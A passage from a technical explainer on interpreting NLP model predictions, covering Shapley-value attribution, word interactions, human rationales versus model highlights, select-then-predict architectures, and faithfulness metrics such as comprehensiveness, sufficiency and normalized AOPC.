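Whichever hospital word comes first adds 2 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1 on average, and the three scores add up to 3.

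The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of it for explaining models and named their version SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). If $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

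$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. "Emergency" comes first in a third of the orders and second, after "her", in a sixth, and it adds 2 points in both cases. In the remaining half, "patient" comes before "emergency", which then adds nothing. The formula gives $\tfrac13 \cdot 2 + \tfrac16 \cdot 2 = 1$, as in the table.

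Four axioms determine these values:

- **Efficiency:** this is completeness again, so the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty texts.
- **Symmetry:** two words that make the same difference in every combination get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a word that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if the target is a sum of two functions, the scores are the sums of the scores for each.

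*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) states the classic result that no other method satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for a slightly different set of properties, including local accuracy, which requires the explanation to reproduce the model's output for the actual input. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee this, as the prediction of 3.5 shows.

### What the axioms leave open

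The axioms determine how to divide credit once $v(S)$ is fixed, but they don't specify what the model's output should be when some words are absent. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of how to define that output as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. One option is to replace the absent words without regard to the remaining words, and another is to average over replacements that are likely given the remaining words. The two agree only when the words occur independently of each other.

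The two options give different results for a model that outputs 1 if "her" is present and 0 otherwise, and ignores "patient". Suppose that in the relevant texts the two words always occur together, in half of the sentences. Under the first option, "her" gets 0.5 and "patient" gets 0. Under the second, knowing that "patient" is present makes "her" certain, so "patient" alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The two words share the credit equally, 0.25 each. The dummy axiom still holds, because it applies to $v$ and not to the model. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the second option, but their best-known algorithm usually approximates it by assuming independence, which is equivalent to using the first.

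An equal division can also hide what matters most. If the sentence had three interchangeable hospital words, each would get 2/3, less than the 1 that "her" gets, so a highlight of the single top word would mark "her". With ten hospital words, each would get 0.2, although together they would still supply 2 of the 3 points. A reader would have to add up the scores of related words to notice this.

### The cost of trying every combination

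Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the words, and a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets. Three words have 8 subsets, 20 words have about a million, and a 300-word review has more than $10^{90}$. So for most texts, software has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

The simplest approach is to pick orders at random. Going through one order of 25 words takes at most 26 runs of the model and gives one contribution for every word, so 100 orders take at most 2,600 runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the toy model, "emergency" contributes either 2 or 0 in each order, with equal probability. After 100 random orders, its estimated score is typically off by about 0.1, and reducing that to 0.01 would take 10,000 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse works better here, because "emergency" comes before "patient"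 in exactly one of the two, so its two contributions always average exactly 1.

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores together, by fitting a linear formula as LIME does but with different weights. A version with $|z|$ of the $n$ words present has the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full and empty texts, which forces the formula to match the model on both. In the toy model, this changes LIME's $0.5 + h + e + p$ to $h + e + p$, and the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For longer texts, the weights favour versions with very few or very many words. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that a single word's effect is most visible in those versions. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs than estimating each word's score separately.

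Scoring groups of tokens instead of single ones also saves time. Madsen and colleagues mention Partition SHAP, which takes about $n^2$ runs instead of $2^n$, according to its documentation. For 25 words, that is 625 runs instead of 33.6 million.

Even leave-one-out takes a lot of computation for prompts of many thousands of tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a method that estimates all the leave-one-out scores from a number of measurements that doesn't grow with prompt length. However, the method partially suppresses tokens and computes gradients, so unlike leave-one-out, it needs access to more than the model's inputs and outputs.

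Text generators often choose words at random, so the same input can give different outputs. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that the scores may then not add up as the efficiency axiom requires. Reusing the first output for each combination restores the axiom, but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging repeated outputs makes the scores more stable, but it takes more runs and doesn't restore the axiom.

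### Words that only make sense together

Two other invented models have the same Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1 for different reasons, so the values don't show that "emergency" and "patient" can replace each other.

| Score for "nurse" | Role of the hospital words | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Interaction of the hospital words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h + 2(e + p - ep)$ | either one is enough | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 |
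| $h + e + p$ | each adds 1 point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| $h + 2ep$ | only work together | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | +2 |

Someone who saw only the Shapley values couldn't predict how removing "emergency" would change the score. It would stay the same in the first model, fall by 1 in the second and fall by 2 in the third. Leave-one-out measures this change, but it misses the hospital context in the first model, and its scores add up to 5 in the third.

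The last column separates the three cases. It measures how much the effect of the pair differs from the sum of the two words' separate effects:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

Here $T$ is the set of other words that are present. A negative value indicates redundancy, and a positive one means the words contribute more together than separately. In real models the value depends on $T$, so an interaction score is a weighted average over all possible sets. Different weights produce different scores, such as the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which extends to groups of any size.

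*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for scoring words together with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from their combination. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence 2 points with both words, 0 with only one of them and 2 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 2, and each word's Shapley value is 0. The interaction is $2 - 0 - 0 + 2 = 4$, which reflects the double negative.

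For tasks that compare two texts, such as fact-checking, a pair of single tokens may be too small to make sense. Sun describes a method that scores pairs of longer spans. It treats tokens as points in a network, linked by their interactions, and uses an algorithm to find groups of closely connected points. In Sun's fact-checking example, one pair might be "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County", which is much easier to recognise as a step in the reasoning than "USA" and "California".

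### Finding interactions in long texts

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the length of the text. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods that checked every combination could handle only about 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000 because it assumes only a few combinations matter.

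SPEX represents the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words. For the toy model, let $c_h$, $c_e$ and $c_p$ be −1 if the word is present and +1 if it is masked. Then

$$s_{\text{nurse}} = 2 - \tfrac12\,(c_h + c_e + c_p + c_e c_p)$$

A function of three words can have up to eight such terms, but this one has only five, and the last is the interaction between the hospital words. SPEX masks words in patterns designed so that each measurement mixes many terms. If few terms are large, many of these mixtures will contain only one large term, and SPEX can identify the words in that term from how its sign changes between patterns. The mathematics comes from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal.

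Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a question whose answer depended on 3 of 128 sentences, and it ranked those three as the most important group of three. They also applied it to a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the familiar wording of the original puzzle caused the error.

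SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a text with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It uses the fact that when a combination of words is important, the smaller combinations within it usually are too, as with "emergency" and "patient" in the formula above. Decision trees learn functions of this kind well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model on masked texts and reads the interactions from them. It predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear formula fitted to the same data.

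That comparison used randomly masked texts, which typically lack about half of their words, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves on texts close to the original. In a second test, which is more relevant to highlights, removing the words that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by the linear formula. The amount of computation is still considerable, since even the smallest setting in these experiments required 4,096 model runs for a 256-word review.

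The trees may also imitate the model imperfectly, so their interactions can differ slightly from the model's. Thies and colleagues correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. The correction can make the estimates less accurate for long inputs or large groups of words, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

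More accurate interactions are not necessarily easier to understand. Kang and colleagues note that going through them by hand can be slow and that they need better ways to display them. In two of Butler and colleagues' tasks, matching the full accuracy of the trees took about 200 terms, too many for a reader to take in as shading on a page.

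## What do "rationale" and "evidence" mean, and can a model be built to rely on them?

The methods described so far score the input of a finished model. Developers can also build a model that selects the relevant text as one of its own steps, and they usually call that text a "rationale" or "evidence". Researchers use the same words for text that people mark, which makes it easy to assume that a model relied on whatever a person would have cited.

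### From annotators' reasons to extracted text

The term "rationale" entered the field in 2007, when Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators to justify the label of each film review, with the aim of training better classifiers. For a positive review, annotators marked the most important words and phrases "that would tell someone to see the movie". The researchers called these passages rationales in their instructions, which Tan (2022) reproduces in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*. Annotators didn't have to mark everything, and they could skim the plot summary.

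In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used "rationale" to mean a short part of the input that a model extracts and that leads to nearly the same prediction as the whole text. Their model learned to extract rationales without any human markings. If the model gives a beer five stars for its appearance, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

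In fact-checking, the usual word is "evidence". FEVER, a 2018 dataset, contains claims to be checked against source texts. Its annotators selected whole sentences and asked themselves whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe that the claim was true or false, which is a judgement about the claim rather than about any model's behaviour.

The film reviews and part of FEVER are now in ERASER, a collection of seven datasets whose average text lengths range from 16 to 4,761 tokens. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls all the human markings rationales and explains the word as "supporting evidence". The collection made it easier to compare models across tasks, but it also used one name for markings that people had made in answer to different questions.

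### True, citable or used

One of Tan's examples from FEVER is the claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released." The source text introduces *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut album, and the next sentence begins "It was released on July 1, 1997".

Both sentences are needed to support the claim, because the second doesn't identify the album. A person asked for a reason might still cite only the second sentence, or just the date. A model might have matched "1997" in the claim with "1997" in the source, in which case it would probably also accept a false claim that mentioned the same year. Or it could have learned the release date during training and ignored the source. In either case, highlighting both sentences would correctly identify the evidence for the claim but misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

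Tan adds that "evidence alone does not explain", because marking the two sentences leaves out the step that connects them (that "it" refers to the album). People may also cite evidence they did not rely on themselves. Tan points to psychology research that found people's reports of their own thinking can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for instance, people may use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race.

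Some labels apply because something is absent from the text, and Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that nobody can highlight an absence. For example, a comment counts as "no personal attack" because it contains no attack.

Researchers disagree about what to call the marked text. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Jacovi and Goldberg reject "rationale" because it attributes human intent to the selection, and prefer "highlight". Tan recommends "evidence" or "rationale" as more precise than "explanation". Both recommendations are meant to stop readers from expecting too much of the marked text.

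### How people mark highlights, and how much they disagree

Annotators' instructions vary even within one task. Zaidan and his co-authors asked for the most important words, while a 2020 study of sentiment asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the markings in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, were collected for a different purpose, to check that each question required more than one sentence.

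DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A correction for chance is necessary because most tokens are unmarked. Two people who each marked 15% of the tokens at random would still agree on about 74.5% of them. If they actually agreed on 90%, kappa would be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

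In ERASER, kappa ranged from 0.62 for a set of yes-or-no questions to 0.85 for FEVER, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. Agreement also varied considerably between documents. For three datasets, including the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote. Because the annotator's own markings counted towards that vote, agreement between two independent people may be lower.

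### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a review reads "The acting is wooden and the plot makes no sense. 3 out of 10." An annotator marks four words, "wooden" and "makes no sense". The table compares two possible highlights with these markings.

| Highlight | Words shared with the annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "acting is wooden", "no sense" | 3 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| "3 out of 10" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

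Precision is the share of the highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the highlight includes. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

ERASER also has a measure for whole phrases. Two phrases match if the number of words they share, divided by the number of words they cover together, is above 0.5. "No sense" matches "makes no sense" (2/3), but "acting is wooden" doesn't match "wooden" (1/3). One of the two phrases matches, so the F1 score for phrases is 0.5. For methods that give every token a score, a third measure captures how well they rank the annotator's tokens above the others, so no cut-off is needed.

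If the classifier relies on explicit ratings like those described earlier, the faithful highlight is the one with an F1 score of 0, and the one with 0.67 would mislead a developer. High overlap therefore shows only that a highlight is plausible, and a model can achieve it by learning to imitate annotators. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite experiments by Carton and others in which human highlights did not always account for the predictions of highly accurate models. A model that performs well on a task may therefore not use the text people would cite.

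Low overlap is hard to interpret too. If "great" occurs twice in a review and the annotator marks it once, a highlight that includes both loses precision, even though the model may well have used both. DeYoung and colleagues reduced this problem by having annotators mark all the supporting text in parts of some datasets. But researchers don't always agree on which datasets are complete. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER's markings as more or less complete, while Carton and others expect them to be incomplete.

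### Models that select before they predict

Lei and colleagues tried to guarantee that the highlighted text was what the model used. Their system has a selector that reads the whole text and produces a mask $z$, a list with a 1 for every word to keep and a 0 for every word to hide. A predictor then sees only the kept words, so no other word can affect its prediction directly.

The two parts learn together from texts and their correct labels. Without further constraints, the selector could keep everything, so Lei and colleagues added two penalties to the prediction error:

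$$\text{cost} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first penalty grows with the number of words kept. The second counts how often the mask switches between keeping and hiding words, which discourages scattered selections. Four neighbouring words in the middle of a text produce two switches, while four isolated words produce eight. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.1, the penalties total 0.6 for the phrase and 1.2 for the isolated words.

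When the system predicted beer reviews' ratings for appearance, up to 96% of the words it selected came from sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. For palate, the best figure was 80%. An attention-based model reached 81% for appearance and 65% for palate. These figures measure agreement with people, so they are evidence of plausibility. (Wiegreffe and Marasović left the beer reviews out of their survey because the dataset has since been retracted.) *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that the system performed about as well as one that used the full text, while usually keeping no more than 30% of it.

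Such a system is difficult to train. Ordinary training makes small adjustments and follows the gradient, but the selector either keeps a word or hides it, with nothing in between. Trying every mask is impossible, since an average beer review of 145 words has more than $10^{43}$ of them. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few masks for each text and estimated the gradient from their costs:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

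In effect, training makes masks with low loss more likely. The estimate is noisy because the loss applies to the whole mask. If a mask keeps five words and the prediction is good, all five get credit, even if only one mattered. In 2019, Bastings and others replaced this estimate with a smoother way of sampling masks that allows ordinary gradients, and reported better performance. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues object in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) that this method also complicates training.

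Their own method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute a score for each token, using attention or gradients, for example.
2. Turn the scores into a highlight by keeping the top-scoring tokens or the best continuous passage of a fixed length. Optionally, train a separate extractor to imitate these selections.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the highlighted text.

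In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the highlights covered 10% to 30% of the text, depending on the dataset. They found that versions of FRESH predicted labels better than the jointly trained systems. They call the highlights "faithful by construction" because the final classifier had no other text to use. They apply this description even if the scores in the first step were not faithful to the first classifier.

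This guarantee rules out only the direct use of hidden words by the final classifier. It doesn't show that the classifier used every word it saw, or how it used them. Hidden words can also influence the result indirectly, because the system's selection step reads the entire text and a hidden word can change what gets selected.

### When the selector has already decided

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) argue that a reader who sees a highlight from such a system will probably assume that the system first selected the important text and then based its decision on that text. But the selector is trained on the same task as the predictor, so it may already have determined the answer when it selects the words. The highlight can then encode the answer in a way that readers don't notice.

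The selector could pass the label to the predictor in a code. For example, it could keep words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the predictor could learn to predict the label from their position, whatever the words were. The selector could also keep commas for one class and full stops for another.

To test whether highlights contained such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from the mask alone, without any words. For news articles in four categories, where chance accuracy is 25%, the classifier was right 41% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system and 35% for FRESH. For one set of film reviews with two classes, the figures were 60% and 52%. In another experiment, they counted punctuation marks, capital letters and words. Counts from the highlighted text predicted the system's decisions better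 than counts from the full text, though for FRESH the improvement was only about one to four percentage points.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used these signals. The mask could be informative without being a code. For example, if negative reviews tended to end with the verdict, a selector that looked for verdicts would mark the end of negative reviews more often. The experiments show that a code is possible and that the design of these systems doesn't prevent one.

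The other possibility is that the selector decides on the label itself and then highlights a plausible reason for it, without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned to imitate human highlights, which would not include "Iran" as a reason. It settles on "negative" because of "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed", from which the predictor also predicts "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision, but the highlight doesn't show this. I think this is the more serious objection in practice, because a code would often look strange, whereas this highlight would look reasonable to anyone inspecting it.

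Hiding most of the text can also cost accuracy. Across nine datasets, Jacovi and Goldberg report that systems like Lei and colleagues' made between 7% and 160% more errors than comparable models that read the full text. For FRESH, the increase ranged from nothing to 90%. (An increase of 90% would take an error rate from 5% to 9.5%.)

### Predicting first

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, which they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first makes a decision from the full text. The selector then looks for a highlight that supports this decision, and the system runs the predictor on the highlight alone to verify that the answer is the same. For the predictor, they suggest a masked language model such as BERT, fine-tuned on both full and randomly highlighted texts so that it can handle either.

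Many highlights could pass this check, so the user can also ask for a contrast. In one example, the classifier labels a story about Ohio suing the retailer Best Buy as science and technology, although the correct category is business. It predicts "business" when given only words that a user might mark as evidence for that category, but predicts "science and technology" again when given a different highlight. Comparing the two highlights helps the user locate the source of the mistake.

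With this order, the selector can't pass a hidden decision to the predictor, because the predictor has already decided, and the explanation can't reduce accuracy. But the check shows only that the highlighted text is enough for the decision, not that the decision depended on it. In the review with the rating, a classifier that relies on "3 out of 10" when it sees the full text may fall back on the reviewer's opinions when the rating is missing. Given only "wooden", it might still answer "negative", so "wooden" would pass verification even though it played no part in the original decision. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the highlight contains everything the predictor considered. Their scheme gives up the guarantee that hidden words had no direct effect in exchange for a more modest claim that the system can check.

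### Training a language model for attribution

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of built-in explanations to a model that generates text. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs changed the training so that certain questions about a prediction would have clearer answers, instead of hiding text from the model when it makes the prediction.

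Masking matters most for highlights, because it gets the model used to seeing the mask token in place of a missing word. When Guide Labs later trained the model to follow instructions, it masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, was trained with masks only in the answers at this stage.

The token scores still come from integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. The paper describes the path from the mask to the actual word as consisting of states that occur in training, but this is true only of the two ends. The points in between are blends of mask and word, which don't occur in training. The paper also defines a token's importance as the change in the output when a mask replaces it. Integrated gradients match this definition only if the method moves one token at a time.

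The more unusual part of the design deals with concepts, such as a topic or a tone. Just before the output, a module rewrites the model's internal vector as the sum of a part for named concepts, $c_{\text{named}}$, a part for unnamed concepts, $c_{\text{unnamed}}$, and a remainder $r$. The logit for any output token $y$ then splits exactly into three contributions:

$$\text{logit}(y) = w_y \cdot c_{\text{named}} + w_y \cdot c_{\text{unnamed}} + w_y \cdot r$$

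Here $w_y$ is the output vector for that token. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts by having language models label a large sample of text. There are three times as many unnamed concepts. A single prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

The split is exact, but it applies only to the last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers turned the words into concepts, and those layers may already have largely determined the answer, much like the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. The paper describes a related danger, that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, in which case its contribution would be numerically correct but its label would mislead the reader.

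After instruction training, the concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean that people can understand 89% of a prediction. Instruction training also increased the statistical overlap between the named and unnamed parts, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes.

Steerling-8B scores within the range of similar models but below the best of them. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size. Afterwards it averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 to 55.4 for five others. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these comparisons don't show how much interpretability itself affects performance. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept module,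 and concluded that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale. The evidence for this is less certain for the smallest models, where the module made up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. There was some trade-off between interpretability and performance, because removing the unexplained remainder altogether hurt performance enough that Guide Labs kept it.

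The best evidence that the concepts matter comes from changing them. When Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the model's internal state, the generated text expressed that concept much more strongly but became less fluent. This was unreliable at first, and in a late version from the initial training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The results improved after Guide Labs trained the model specifically to respond to such changes. Putting a concept on the path to the output was therefore not enough to make it a reliable way to control the text.

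There is no comparable evidence for the token highlights. The paper's four main measures of interpretability all concern concepts, and none tests whether the scores for input tokens are right. Based on the paper's definition of faithfulness, one could test the scores by using them to predict what will happen when particular tokens are masked, then masking those tokens and comparing the results with the predictions.

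## Does a highlight show what the model used?

Some attribution methods reliably find the words that matter when a model follows a simple rule that researchers already know. For ordinary predictions, nobody knows the correct highlight, so researchers test highlights indirectly, usually by editing the text and running the model again. Lyu and colleagues note that there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. Most studies that assess it use only one test, and their results are often incompatible.

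### Removing the highlight, or removing everything else

The two most common tests come from the ERASER collection of datasets. Let $f$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class, $x$ the full text and $r$ the highlighted part. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the model's prediction after removing the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other words. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a sufficient highlight gets a low score. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction without the words meant to explain it.

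The toy model of the nurse sentence gives "nurse" 1 point for "her" and 2 points if at least one hospital word is present, for a total of 3. The tests give the following results with this score as the target.

| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with nothing else | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| emergency | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| her, emergency | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
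| emergency, patient | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Of the two-word highlights, "emergency" and "patient" have the better comprehensiveness, but "her" and "emergency" have the better sufficiency. The two tests rank the highlights differently, even though we know exactly how this model works, because the hospital words are redundant. "Her" and "emergency" are enough to reproduce the full score, but if "emergency" is removed, "patient" plays the same role. Sufficiency therefore helps a reader find out what would have been enough for the prediction, but removing the hospital context from the sentence means removing both hospital words.

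BERT's heat map for the real sentence also marked "her" and "emergency". If BERT worked like the toy model, that map would have perfect sufficiency even though it left out one of the two hospital words.

### Averaging over highlights of different sizes

Most attribution methods score every token, so a researcher has to decide how many tokens count as the highlight. In one approach, DeYoung and colleagues marked as many tokens as human annotators had marked on average in the same dataset. In the other, they averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and compared them with results from random scores.

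Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a finer version that removes one token at a time until none are left. If $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$ highest-ranked tokens, the average is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x) - f(x_{-i})\big]$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". This version measures comprehensiveness. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens first gives the average for sufficiency.

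| Ranking in the toy model | Average comprehensiveness | Average sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| her, emergency, patient | (1 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 | (0 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 |
| emergency, patient, her | (0 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 | (1 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 |
| emergency, her, patient | (0 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.33 | (0 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.33 |

Averaging doesn't resolve the conflict, because the last ranking has the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency. The averages also depend only on the order of the tokens, not the sizes of their scores. The Shapley values for this model are 1, 1 and 1, so the software would have to break the tie arbitrarily, and the result would depend on how.

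Edin and colleagues identify another problem: the range of possible averages differs between models. The three invented models used earlier to explain interactions have the same total score and the same Shapley values, but their ranges differ.

| Score for "nurse" | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| $h + 2(e + p - ep)$ | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| $h + e + p$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
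| $h + 2ep$ | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The worst ranking for the third model gets a higher comprehensiveness than the best ranking for the first. Someone who compared the raw averages would conclude that the third model had more faithful explanations, when in fact it just reacts more strongly to missing words. The solution is to rescale each average by the limits for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

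(For the second model this is 0 divided by 0, because every ranking is equally good.)

Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short customer reviews, the highest possible average was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unscaled averages across models. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It had much less effect on the ranking of attribution methods for a single model (the rank correlation before and after was 0.81 to 0.99), so studies that compare methods on one model are largely unaffected by this problem.

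Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the tokens, which is feasible only for very short texts. An approximate search took about ten minutes per 512-token text with BERT, and classifiers of news articles needed a search 200 times as wide as the other classifiers did.

### Texts the model never saw

Both tests give the model text with words masked. The nurse sentence has 11 words, counting the blank. Masking a two-word highlight leaves 27% of the sentence masked, including the blank, and masking everything except the highlight leaves 82% masked. BERT's original training selected only 15% of tokens for prediction, so both inputs are unusual for it, and the sufficiency input is much more unusual.

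Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that models can behave strangely on inputs with words removed. They repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When they reduced the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

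As a highlight of the question, "did" has a sufficiency of $0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13$. Lower scores are better, so this beats the 0 that counts as perfect, yet a developer can learn almost nothing from the highlight about how the model handled the full question. Other questions were also cut to a few words, and the reduced versions averaged 2.3 words. People's scores on the same task fell from 81 to 32 when they saw the reduced versions, and they showed little preference between these and randomly shortened questions.

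The importance scores were unstable too. In another question, deleting one supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence, since nothing in training lowers a model's confidence on nonsense inputs. When they trained the models to give uncertain predictions on reduced inputs, the average length of the reduced questions rose to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. All of these models predate BERT, so the numbers may not apply to later models.

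Other researchers had already objected that accuracy might drop because the edited text is strange, not because information is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a given trained model the cause is not ambiguous, since removing the words changed the output. But they object that the change may not just reflect what the model has learned from data, as people expect of a highlight. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative and then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask. The model has never seen a mask in this task, so its output for the mask may depend largely on its random starting weights and training settings. The highlight would then partly reflect those weights and settings.

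### Training the model on masked text

One remedy is to train the model on damaged text so that such text is familiar to it. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a copy of every training text that kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points.

The training also lowered many of the test scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the best highlights from a random search scored 55.8 points for comprehensiveness on the ordinary model and 31.6 on the specially trained one. Hase and colleagues explain that when inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Part of a high score may therefore come from the model's fragility rather than the quality of the explanation.

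Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this idea into a complete procedure for RoBERTa:

1. During fine-tuning, leave half of the texts in each batch intact. For each of the others, choose a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and mask that share of the tokens.
2. Check whether the model treats masked texts as normal, by comparing its internal vectors for them with those for randomly masked texts from the validation data.
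3. Mask the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, 10% at a time, for example. Recompute the scores after each step, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy after random masking.

Recomputing the scores matters when words are redundant. In the toy model, "patient" gets a gradient score only after "emergency" is masked, so the second round would identify it.

On 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on intact text, though it took roughly twice as much training. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse on fully masked text than a program that always guesses the most common class, which confirms that the masks disrupted their predictions. Masked fine-tuning eliminated this problem.

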